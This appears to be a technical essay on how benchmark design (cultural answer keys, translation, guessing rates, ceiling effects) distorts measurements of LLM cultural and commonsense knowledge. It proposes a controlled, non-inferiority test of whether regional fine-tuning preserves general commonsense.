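Comparing scores on culturally sensitive questions directly with scores on other questions is also risky. Singh and colleagues found that 14 models scored higher on average on the culturally sensitive questions, probably because models do better in the humanities than in medicine and science. In a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind per language, they scored lower on the culturally sensitive ones. The ranking of the models also changed more on the culturally sensitive questions, with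 5.7 rank changes per language compared with 3.4 on the others. Some of that difference arises because the researchers measured changes against the ranking on the full sample, 72% of which consists of the other questions.

MMLU tests academic knowledge, so audits of commonsense tests are more relevant. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) had three experts label random samples from CommonsenseQA and its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, to estimate how many questions require knowledge that people usually look up or learn from others rather than from their own experience. The share was 27% for CommonsenseQA, give or take nine points, and 56% for the successor. The four models they tested scored four to seven points lower on the genuine commonsense questions than on the others, so the full test overstates a model's commonsense.

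This audit doesn't show how many questions are cultural. One CommonsenseQA 2.0 question, about whether electrons are smaller than mesons, is neither commonsense nor cultural. A question can also count as commonsense and have different answers in different countries. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall in CommonsenseQA scores after ablation comes from cultural questions.

In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) show that the answers to some commonsense questions differ between Ghana and the United States. They picked 200 questions from CommonsenseQA and two similar tests because they expected Ghanaians to disagree with the official answer. People in both countries then wrote and rated new answers. For example, Americans favoured a piggy bank for saving coins, while Ghanaians favoured a susu box. The final test has 175 questions on which at least three-quarters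 of the annotators in each country agreed.

When the question named no country, Llama 3 70B chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23% of the time. When it saw only the answer options, it chose each about 42% of the time. Something in these supposedly neutral questions therefore steers the model towards American answers. Acquaye and colleagues chose the questions by hand, so their work doesn't show what share of CommonsenseQA has this problem. But a model that learned to answer as Ghanaians do would score lower on such questions without being any worse at everyday inference.

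*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes different problems in HellaSwag: grammatical errors, nonsensical text and answers that a model can infer from the options alone. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that Chizhov and colleagues often got the same answer from a model after replacing the question with irrelevant text, so they made a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag. These audits examined the quality of the questions rather than their cultural content. A model that can answer without reading the scene can lose some of its ability to make everyday inferences and keep its score, so these flaws can hide interference rather than falsely suggest it.

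### Four points or none

A hypothetical example shows how much the cultural questions can matter. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions on a general test depend on American life, and a developer tests a model before and after training it on Ghanaian customs.

| Questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 800 that have the same answer everywhere | 640 (80%) | 640 (80%) |
| 200 that depend on American life | 160 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
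| All 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 760 (76%) |

On the full test, the model loses four points. Without the 200 American questions it loses nothing. In general,

change in score = s × (change on cultural questions) + (1 − s) × (change on the others)

where s is the share of cultural questions, so here the change is 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 0 = −4. The 40 lost answers might still matter to a developer with American users, but they are a loss of knowledge about another culture, not of general commonsense.

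By the same formula, questions about the culture a model is learning can hide a loss on the other questions. *Ko-PIQA* (Choi, Kim and Son, 2025) is a Korean test of physical commonsense in which 87 of the 441 questions (19.7%) involve Korean things such as kimchi refrigerators and underfloor heating. If Korean training raised a model's score on those questions by 20 points and lowered its score on the rest by five, its total score would hardly change.

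The test's published scores suggest that such uneven results are realistic. KANANA 1.5 8B, a model specialised in Korean, scored 79% on the Korean-specific questions and 67% overall, which implies about 64% on the rest, so its overall score understates its knowledge of Korean life and overstates its general physical commonsense. Six of the seven models scored higher on the Korean-specific questions than overall, and the seventh scored only 0.3 points lower, although the paper's abstract says that models particularly struggle with these questions.

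### Reasoning and language in cultural tests

Tests of cultural knowledge have the opposite problem, because answering a question about a custom also takes general skills. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to separate cultural knowledge from those skills. It uses 100 templates, each labelled with one or more of seven kinds of reasoning, such as causal, mathematical or commonsense, and one or more of 22 cultural topics, such as food, naming or funerals. People from 20 countries filled the templates with local content in English and then translated the questions into their own language. One template lists four gifts and asks how many are suitable for a friend's wedding in a given country.

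Each of the 1,977 resulting scenarios also has a true statement and a false one, which the model judges separately. The table shows average results for 21 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

| Models | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, local language | Overall, with true/false | Both statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, with reasoning | 82.4% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 62.1% |
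| Closed, without reasoning | 78.1% | 75.8% | 74.8% | 48.4% |
| Open | 60.4% | 53.6% | 58.0% | 18.2% |

Some scores depend heavily on the language of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 54% of the questions right in English and 43% in the local languages, although both versions describe the same customs. If training in Amharic or Yoruba closed that gap, the model's cultural score would rise by 11 points even if it learned no new customs.

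Turning on reasoning also changed scores, raising DeepSeek V3.1's overall score from 68.6% to 75.1% but lowering Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75.7% to 71.2%. The models presumably knew the same customs either way, though reasoning may have helped DeepSeek recall them. The hardest templates all ask "how many". The models got only 38% of the wedding-gift questions right, but that doesn't mean they know little about gifts, because a mistake about any one of the four items makes the whole answer wrong. The same is true in the Medium format of *CultureForest*, although in the counting questions opposite mistakes can cancel out.

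The last column of the table reflects a tendency to give both statements in a pair the same answer more than a lack of knowledge. Open models averaged 57% on single statements, so if their errors were random, they would have gotten both statements right about 32% of the time. They did so only 18% of the time. The published averages imply that they got exactly one right about three-quarters of the time, which happens only when a model calls both statements true or both false.

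Skills like these make cultural knowledge and general commonsense look more closely linked than they are. If fine-tuning makes a model worse at counting or at reading Zulu, its cultural and general scores both fall, even if it has lost no cultural knowledge. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such supporting skills separately and allowing for them when interpreting the main score. Macaron makes this easier because a researcher can check whether a drop is spread over all kinds of reasoning or confined to counting. But its 100 templates can't cover every combination of seven kinds of reasoning and 22 topics well. Every Macaron question also has cultural content, so the benchmark can't measure general commonsense separately.

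Cultural scores reflect more than language and reasoning. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,191 riddles from 62 communities. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". To solve it, a model has to read the date in the German order, as 9 November, and recall that Germans call it the *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate. The best model solved 79% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% of those in Lumasaba, a Ugandan language, or Mongondow, an Indonesian one. Translating the riddles of five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the gap to well-documented languages. Translation can remove clues, so language may explain somewhat more than a fifth of the gap, but missing cultural knowledge probably explains much of the rest.

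### Translated and locally written questions

Developers can test commonsense in another language by translating existing questions or having local people write new ones. *Global PIQA* (2025) includes both kinds of question. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed, and its later results include leading models from early 2026. The table compares the two parts, with scores for Gemma 4 31B, the best open model tested.

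| | Parallel questions | Locally written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language varieties | 131 | 136 |
| Questions per language | 103 | 100 |
| Answer options | 4 | 2 |
| Local culture | Avoided as far as possible | In 59.9% of questions |
| Gemma 4 31B, accuracy | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, share of the way from guessing to a perfect score | 77% | 70% |

By raw accuracy, Gemma did slightly better on the locally written questions than on the parallel ones. But the locally written questions have two options, so guessing gives 50%, while the parallel questions have four, so guessing gives only 25%. After correcting for guessing, Gemma did better on the parallel questions. The difference in the number of options is enough to change whether its cultural or general commonsense appears stronger.

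The best closed models averaged over 90% on both parts. Yet on the parallel questions, even the best of them scored 68 points lower in its weakest language than in its strongest. These questions are about things like the properties of objects and the order of events, and are the same in every language, so a model that answers them in English has the commonsense they require. The gap must come mainly from differences in how well the model reads each language, and perhaps partly from the translations. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, no model got more than 33% right, not far above guessing.

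A translated commonsense test therefore also measures how well a model knows the language. If regional alignment improves a model's Swahili, its score on Swahili commonsense questions can rise even as its commonsense gets slightly worse, which hides interference. If the training damages another language, scores in that language fall, which looks like interference even if the model's commonsense is intact. Both effects may have contributed to Tiny Aya's results on Global MMLU, where it gained four points in Swahili and lost almost six in English.

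Some questions can't be translated into every language. In at least 25 of the languages in *Global PIQA*, the same verb means both "melt" and "dissolve", so a question about what happens to sugar no longer had one right answer. The researchers dropped six questions from every language for reasons like this, and two more from Ekpeye alone because it has no words for north, south, east and west. A developer who relies on unchecked machine translation would keep such questions. They make the test less sensitive, because a model that can only guess at a question is already at chance and can't do worse.

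Locally written questions avoid awkward translations, but their difficulty varies from one language to the next. The best score fell from 92% on parallel questions to 72% on local ones in Lingala, and from 95% to 76% in Plateau Malagasy. The researchers read these drops as a sign that models are better at the languages than at the cultural knowledge, though they warn about the uneven difficulty. That problem affects comparisons between Lingala and Malagasy, but comparing a model's scores on the same local questions before and after training avoids most of it.

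### Whose answers count as correct

Every answer key is based on the answers that some group of people considers right. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) makes this explicit by scoring a model on how often it agrees with the majority of a human group. The same model can get a different score if the group changes. Most cultural tests use a country as the group, which works poorly for a country as varied as India.

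For INDICA, the test in *Common to Whom?*, five people from each of five Indian regions answered 611 questions about everyday life. An answer counted as a region's only if at least four of its five people agreed on it. All five regions had such an answer to 132 questions, and the answers matched on 52 of them, which is the 39.4% mentioned in the opening section. Answers differed about games at harvest festivals, for example, with people in the south naming jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, and people in central India naming kite flying.

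A national answer key marks some correct regional answers as wrong. Depending on the pair, two regions agreed on between 60% and 68% of the questions that both had answered. A model that gave the correct southern answer to every question would score only 60% against a key written in the east. If a developer successfully trained a model on southern customs, its score could therefore rise only slightly or even fall, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the training had taught it little about India or had made it worse.

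The true agreement is probably higher than these figures, because the researchers counted two answers as the same only if they described exactly the same practice. For example, they treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about auspicious fabrics. Five people are also a small sample for a region of hundreds of millions of people. But even under a looser rule, jallikattu and kite flying would still be different answers.

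When a question doesn't name a region, models tend to favor answers from certain regions. In one study, eight leading models answered 79 questions whose options came from different regions. They chose the answers from central and northern India 30 to 40% more often than if they had chosen evenly across regions. A national answer key that favors the same regions would reward this tendency, and a model that became more balanced would lose points.

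### Correct labels and poor explanations

A model can also choose the right label for the wrong reason. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, on four sets of questions about whether some behaviour is acceptable. The models answered each question twice, once with only a label and once with a label and a short explanation. GPT-5 graded the explanations from 0 to 1, using a different criterion for each set.

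| Questions | What the explanation had to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Include every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | Refer to the norm of the right subgroup, such as an ethnic group | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA | Explain what a symbol means in the culture | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo conclude that models with 75 to 82% accuracy "collapse into fluent yet culturally inappropriate explanations" when asked to justify their judgements. If so, a test that checks only labels could miss a real loss of cultural knowledge, because a model that can no longer explain why a gesture is rude might still guess the right label.

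The scores don't fully support such a strong conclusion. Under NormAd's grading instructions, an explanation fails if it leaves out any essential part of the norm, so a score of 0.55 may reflect incomplete explanations rather than inappropriate ones. *CultureForest* reports a similar drop from multiple choice to open answers, mostly because the answers were incomplete. Asking for an explanation also seems to have helped the models choose labels. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and here weights each type of label equally, was 0.74 with explanations and 0.67 without. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that tests of labels alone overestimate the models.

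Grading explanations also tests general writing ability, so a model that writes less clearly after fine-tuning would lose points without losing any cultural knowledge. The graders also sometimes confused length with coherence until Vo and Koyejo corrected for it. Phrasing can affect scores even when models give only an answer. Nguyen and colleagues had native speakers mark over 68,000 answers to their riddles and found that accepting only exact matches with the official answer missed many valid ones and changed the ranking of the models. If regional training changed how a model phrases its answers, its exact-match score could fall even if it had lost no knowledge.

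Partial credit can also narrow the gap between models. On INDICA, Qwen3-VL had the highest share of fully correct answers, at 20.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest, at 13.4%. When partly correct answers got half a point, the two models scored almost the same, at 51.6% and 51.1%.

### What "neutral" means in NormAd

In NormAd, a model is asked only whether the behaviour in a story is acceptable, and it can answer yes, no or "neither". Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined the benchmark's 2,615 stories, of which 797 are labelled "neutral". These 797 were made by pairing a story with a norm from an unrelated culture, so "neutral" means that the norm doesn't apply. This label is a problem because the model has to decide both whether the norm applies and whether the behaviour follows it, but can give only one answer.

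One version of the test gives the model the norm itself, another gives a country and a general value, and the third gives only a country. The table shows averages for seven models, two of them from the leading families of 2026.

| What the model sees | Accuracy on all stories | Neutral stories answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The norm | 78% | 47% |
| A country and a value | 61% | 14% |
| Only a country | 55% | 5% |

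A model given only a country can't tell that a norm doesn't apply, because it isn't shown the norm. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65% on this version and got every neutral story wrong, so it must have got 94% of the other 1,818 stories right. The overall score understates the model's extensive knowledge of local etiquette.

The score also depends on how willing a model is to answer "neither". When Singh and colleagues added a sentence that allowed this answer without explaining it, accuracy on the neutral stories rose from 47% to 66% for models that were shown the norm. Their accuracy on the other stories fell from 92% to 89%, so the overall score rose by nearly four points without any added knowledge. Fine-tuning can also change how willing a model is to answer "neither", so a rise or fall of a few points on NormAd may not reflect a change in knowledge. This may partly explain the eight-point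 gain that Sahu and colleagues got from adding labels to their training data.

Asking separately whether the norm applied and whether the behaviour followed it mostly solved the problem for the two leading models when they were shown the norm. It didn't work for the five small open models, which had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Even when shown the norm, they were 38 points more likely to say it didn't apply when the behaviour broke it than when the behaviour followed it, although it applied equally in both cases. Many of the training and neuron studies use models of about this size.

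### Ceilings and floors

As the opening section noted, a very easy test can miss a moderate loss. This is called a ceiling effect, and it matters more as models improve. A simple model of test scores shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. Take a general test on which the model scores 98% and a cultural test on which it scores 75%, and suppose that each test has questions of equal difficulty. If training lowers the model's ability by half a unit on both, the general score falls by 1.3 points, to 96.7%, and the cultural score by 10.5 points, to 64.5%. The damage is the same, but the results look like a large cultural loss with commonsense almost intact. Scores near the ceiling vary less by chance, which makes small losses somewhat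 easier to detect, but not by enough to cancel the effect.

Ceiling effects make entangled abilities look separate when the general test is the easier one. If the cultural test is too easy, cultural knowledge can look unaffected while commonsense appears to suffer. Vo and Koyejo suspect that their models had reached the ceiling on CASA. For the closed models that average over 90% on *Global PIQA*, the test has little room to show changes in most languages, though it can still detect them in languages where the models are weak, such as Ekpeye and Idoma. Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further, since a model that scores 97% may have answered every question correctly if 3% of the official answers are wrong.

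Small models more often have the opposite problem, a floor effect. A model that is already guessing can't get much worse, so training can appear to preserve an ability the model never had. On Macaron's true/false questions, where guessing gives 50%, Qwen2.5 7B scored 52.6% in both English and the local languages. Even losing all its cultural knowledge would probably have lowered that score by less than three points.

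## How to test that regional alignment preserves general commonsense

Developers usually check a regionally aligned model by comparing its scores on a general benchmark with those of the model it came from, and conclude from close scores that nothing was lost. But close scores may only mean that the test was too short or too easy to detect a loss, and if a score does change, the comparison can't show why. A more complete test needs additional models, several kinds of question and a limit on the acceptable loss. In the example below, a developer fine-tunes an open model on Indonesian customs.

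### Four models

The developer compares the starting model with three further-trained versions of it:

- the aligned model, trained on Indonesian customs
- a control model, trained on the same amount of non-cultural data
- an other-region model, trained on the customs of, say, Egypt.

The training data for the three should match in language, format and length, and the developer should use the same learning rate and number of steps for each. The table gives invented scores on a general commonsense test and the most likely cause of each pattern.

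| Starting model | Control | Other region | Aligned | Likely cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 77 | 77 | 77 | Any further training with this recipe |
| 80 | 80 | 77 | 77 | Cultural data, whatever the region |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 77 | The Indonesian data in particular |

Only the last two rows suggest that cultural content interferes with commonsense. The loss in the first row is ordinary forgetting, which replay may prevent. Any loss affects users of the aligned model, whatever its cause, so the claim that commonsense survived depends on comparing the aligned model with the starting model. The other two models help explain any loss.

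Data with no cultural content is hard to find. Attia and colleagues point out that even the grammar questions they used as a control carry some cultural content, because Arabic speakers wrote them. Some popular general datasets would be much worse controls. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,007 cultural examples and added 1,668 from the Aya Dataset to limit forgetting. Aya is reasonable for that purpose, but Sahu and colleagues labelled 68% of its prompts as cultural, so a control model trained on it would also learn about culture.

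The style of the text should match too. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) compared nine models trained on Québec French with the same training budget. Eight got worse at understanding regional expressions when the training text was all informal. If the Indonesian data came from forum posts and the control data from textbooks, the difference in style could affect scores as much as the difference in subject.

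### Several training runs

The developer should train each of the three models several times with different random seeds, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that three runs of the same recipe differed by up to 7.7 points. Chance also affects results for compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compression methods that each use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In five of eight comparisons, using a different sample changed which method scored higher.

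Repeating the test on the same trained model is not enough, because it doesn't show how much the results would differ if the model were trained again. Attia and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but the seeds changed only the order of the answer options.

Training three models with five seeds each takes 15 runs. That is practical when each run uses a few thousand examples, but not for continual pre-training on 210 billion tokens, the amount used to train the Swallow model. A developer working at that scale could first run the full design on a small share of the text, though this may miss a loss that appears only with more training.

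### Four sets of questions

| Set | Example | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | What happens to a glass of water left in a freezer overnight? | A loss of general commonsense, or of skill at taking the test |
| Universal, set in the region | Dewi, in Bandung, leaves a glass of water in the freezer overnight. What happens to it? | If the first set holds steady, the setting disturbs everyday inference |
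| Target culture | A guest in Jakarta hands the host a wrapped present. What does the host do with it? | The alignment failed |
| Other cultures | The same question, set in Chicago | Forgetting, or use of the Indonesian answer in the wrong place |

People from several regions should screen the universal questions, ideally by answering them without seeing the official answer. If they are asked only whether a question is universal, they may overlook a local assumption, such as the piggy bank in the Ghanaian study.

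Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, screened a large set of norms this way, except that their annotators labelled norms instead of answering questions. Three annotators judged whether each norm applied everywhere or only in one culture, and a norm was kept if at least two confirmed its proposed label. This left 3,323 of 4,345 candidates, including 975 universal norms. Two out of three is a lenient standard for "universal", but the annotators agreed unanimously on 93% of the universal norms, so a stricter rule would have removed few of them. These norms can't serve as the first set of questions because they are mostly ethical rules, such as the ban on torture, rather than everyday facts.

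MMLU is also a poor choice, because it tests academic knowledge. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models and concluded that the total score mainly reflects recall of facts. That conclusion may be too strong, since the models' abilities on MMLU's scientific and non-scientific halves correlated at 0.965.

The universal questions should contain no local words. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single word, such as "omakase" for Japan, can shift a model's answers towards that culture. This effect is useful in the second set, because a name and a city are enough to indicate the culture without changing the problem.

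For the third and fourth sets, the developer can ask the same question about different places. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared competition on everyday knowledge, does this with identical English questions and different answer options for different regions. This prevents a model from doing well by learning one answer per question.

### Local answers in the wrong place

An aligned model makes an over-application error when it gives the local answer where it doesn't hold, for example by saying that a host in Chicago will put a present aside unopened. Accuracy alone can't separate this error from forgetting. Suppose a model's score on 100 four-option questions about the United States falls from 70 to 60, and one wrong option in each question is the Indonesian answer. If the model has only forgotten American customs, the ten new errors should be spread over the three wrong options, so about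 three will be the Indonesian answer. If nearly all ten are the Indonesian answer, the model is over-applying what it learned.

Liang and colleagues distinguish three errors of this kind. Inflation is treating a local norm as universal, deflation is treating a universal norm as local, and displacement is assigning a local norm to the wrong culture. They tested 21 models and found that the most common error depended on how they questioned the models.

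| Task | Inflation | Deflation |
|---|---|---|
| Label a norm as universal or local | At most 8% | Up to 70% |
| Say whether a norm belongs to each of four countries, one at a time | Up to 33% | At most 2% |

The 33% probably includes some correct answers. In the second task, a model made an inflation error if it linked a norm to any country except the one it came from. One norm from China is not to stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. This is also bad manners in Japan, so a model that linked the norm to Japan would have been right. For the same reason, the test for Indonesia should avoid questions on which Malaysians and Indonesians would agree.

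The developer should measure over-application in the model's ordinary answers rather than by asking it to classify norms. Six models labelled at least 97% of norms correctly, yet they accepted the claim or gave other wrong advice 40–42% of the time when Liang and colleagues showed them false claims about where a norm applies. GPT-5.5 both wrote the claims and graded the replies, so the exact figures are uncertain. All 21 models were finished products, so the study doesn't show that regional alignment causes these errors. Comparing the aligned model with the starting model on the fourth set would show whether it does.

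### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A standard significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they don't, there may be no difference, or there may be too few questions to detect one. A developer who wanted to find no loss could therefore do so by using very few questions.

This mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded that two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the only basis was a non-significant difference. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as equivalent.

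Soegeng and colleagues' results show why a limit is needed. After their cultural training, the model's average fell from 49.3% to 48.4% on a multilingual version of HellaSwag and from 54.8% to 53.4% on Global MMLU. They describe its general abilities as "largely intact". That may well be right if the limit is a two-point drop, but the Global MMLU result fails a one-point limit.

Developers can test whether general commonsense is preserved with a non-inferiority test, a method often used in drug trials. They set a limit on the acceptable loss, then calculate the largest plausible loss given the results. The model passes only if that loss is below the limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends basing the limit on the smallest difference that matters in practice and setting it before seeing any data. For a regional developer, the limit might be half the gap in score between the starting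 model and the next smaller one, since a larger loss would remove much of the reason for using the bigger model.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows how much can depend on when the limit is chosen. The paper discloses that its three-point limit was chosen after the results were in. Two of its comparisons had adjusted p-values of 0.051, just above the usual 5% threshold, so both would have passed with a slightly wider limit.

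### The arithmetic for 1,221 questions

The developer gives both models the same questions and counts the answers that change. Let b be the number that go from right to wrong, c the number that go from wrong to right, and N the number of questions. Then

loss = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the loss, so the standard error depends mainly on the share of answers that change. CommonsenseQA's development set has 1,221 questions, so if 10% of the answers change, b + c is 122 and the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, or about 1.5 points. The table applies a two-point limit to two possible results.

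| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Observed loss | Upper bound | Within the limit? | Significant loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 59 | 0.3 points | 1.8 points | Yes | No |
| 67 | 55 | 1.0 points | 2.5 points | No | No |

Neither loss is statistically significant, but only the smaller one supports a claim that general commonsense was preserved. The larger one is inconclusive because the true loss could be zero or could be more than two points.

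The confidence level also has to be fixed in advance. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter because it multiplies the standard error by 1.96 instead of 1.645. With that interval, even the smaller loss in the table would just miss the limit, at 2.1 points.

It is essential to match the answers question by question. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that ignoring this matching would overstate the error by a factor of about 2.2 for a model that scores 50% with 10% of its answers changing. For a model that scores 80% on the 1,221 questions, the margin of error would grow from 1.5 to 2.7 points, so the model would fail a two-point limit even if its measured score had not dropped.

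To plan a test, the developer needs the number of questions that gives a model with no true loss a good chance of passing. For an 80% chance, Singh's formula gives

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (share of answers that change) / limit²

If 10% of answers change, a test with a two-point limit on lost accuracy needs about 1,550 questions, and one with a one-point limit needs about 6,200. With 1,221 questions, a model that had lost no accuracy would pass the two-point limit about 71% of the time.

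It is plausible that light fine-tuning changes ten percent of answers. In Attia and colleagues' experiments, about 9% of answers about customs changed after training on proverbs or poetry. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, the median was 12%, but a quarter were above 22%. Those comparisons involve compressed models, so they are mostly useful here as a rough guide. At 22%, the margin on 1,221 questions is 2.2 points, and a model would have to improve slightly to pass.

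The true margin can be larger than these figures because questions written from the same template or on the same subject aren't independent. The 1,221 questions may therefore carry much less information than 1,221 independent ones would. Paquin and Jain put MMLU's effective sample size closer to its 57 subjects than to its 14,042 questions.

The true loss can also vary with the training seed. If its standard deviation across seeds is one point, a single run has a standard error of √(0.9² + 1²), or about 1.35 points, and a margin of 2.2 points. Averaging five runs reduces the margin to about 1.7 points.

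### Checking that the test can detect a loss

A bad test makes two models look alike, which hides an improvement in an ordinary comparison but helps the model pass a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency calls the ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity", and says that a trial with doubtful sensitivity may be impossible to interpret. Where ethics allow, it prefers to add a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial couldn't have detected a weak new drug either.

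A developer can check whether the universal questions would detect a loss of commonsense by testing them on a deliberately damaged copy of the starting model. One way to damage the copy is to fine-tune it on narrow data at a high learning rate until it loses about three points on a separate commonsense test. If it doesn't also score measurably lower on the universal questions, they are too easy, too few or too noisy to show that the aligned model is unharmed.

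### Lost or withheld commonsense

If the aligned model fails, a recovery test can show whether it has lost the ability or stopped using it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model to answer questions about 100,000 people, then taught it about 20,000 more. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

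To check whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% early in the new training and was still 96% at the end. Because the people were invented, the model could not have inferred the tested answers from the retrained ones, so it must have kept the knowledge.

Results on commonsense questions are harder to interpret, because practice on one half might teach a skill that helps with the other. The developer should therefore give the starting model the same brief retraining. Suppose the starting model rises from 80% to 81% while the aligned model rises from 74% to 80.5%. The gap has shrunk from six points to half a point, so most of the commonsense that seemed lost was probably still in the aligned model but hard to access. If the aligned model reached only 75%, the six-point gap would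 remain, and it would be more likely that the model had really lost that commonsense.

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt takes less compute than training and doesn't change the weights, so it is less likely to teach the model anything lasting. For questions about other cultures, the developer can also name the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found that this draws out knowledge that models otherwise don't show, but also makes their answers more stereotyped. An answer that the model gets right only when the country is named may therefore reflect a stereotype rather than knowledge.

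A model that recovers when its prompt includes solved examples still fails the preservation test, since users won't supply them with their questions. But the developer then knows that a small repair may be enough.

### How losses grow with training

The developer should also save several checkpoints during training and test each one, along with the control model at the same points. This gives a dose-response curve, which shows how the scores change with the amount of cultural training. Plotting the loss in commonsense against the gain in cultural knowledge shows whether the model learned most of the customs before its commonsense began to decline.

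Testing only one checkpoint can give misleading results. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found cases in which a model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it kept learning new ones, and then slowly declined. The collapse happened when the new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary. Learning them shifted the model's internal states in a shared direction, which favoured the new kind of answer and hid the old ones without erasing them.

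A dataset about one country is somewhat similar, because many of its answers are local foods, names and places. Training on it could push a model towards Indonesian answers in general, which would look like over-application. This is speculative, since Palit and colleagues studied invented biographies, not customs. Waiting for the model to recover by itself would also be risky. In their experiment with a pretrained language model, recall returned only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers, and a question that mentions Jakarta gives a strong clue.

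Some losses can also appear sooner than others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all questions, including on topics left out of training. Their ability to answer from the other side when told to do so declined more gradually.

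In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Brief training in recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default. A regional developer who tested only default answers would miss this loss, and would need to test earlier checkpoints to find out when it began.

### What published studies have covered

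| Study | Part of the design it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (*CulFiT*) | Commonsense tests before and after cultural training | No non-cultural control |
| Soegeng and colleagues | A commonsense test in 30 languages | No limit on the acceptable loss |
| Attia and colleagues | A control of similar size, with confidence intervals | No general commonsense test |
| Almheiri and colleagues | Examples from other regions | No non-cultural control or general commonsense test |
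| Yamamoto and colleagues | Several learning rates and checkpoints | No commonsense test after training |
| Dierking and colleagues | Many checkpoints and a recovery test | Tested values, not commonsense |
| Liang and colleagues | Screened norms and a measure of over-application | No training |

None of the training studies in the table reports a non-inferiority test of general commonsense. Attia and colleagues' experiment would be the easiest to extend, because it already has a control and each run uses only about 1,000 examples. It would need universal questions, a model trained on the customs of a region outside the Arab world, and repeated training with different seeds. It would also need more than its current 180 questions about customs. If 10% of answers change, a test of that size has a margin of error of nearly four points, so it couldn't establish that even a model's knowledge of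 customs had fallen by no more than two points.
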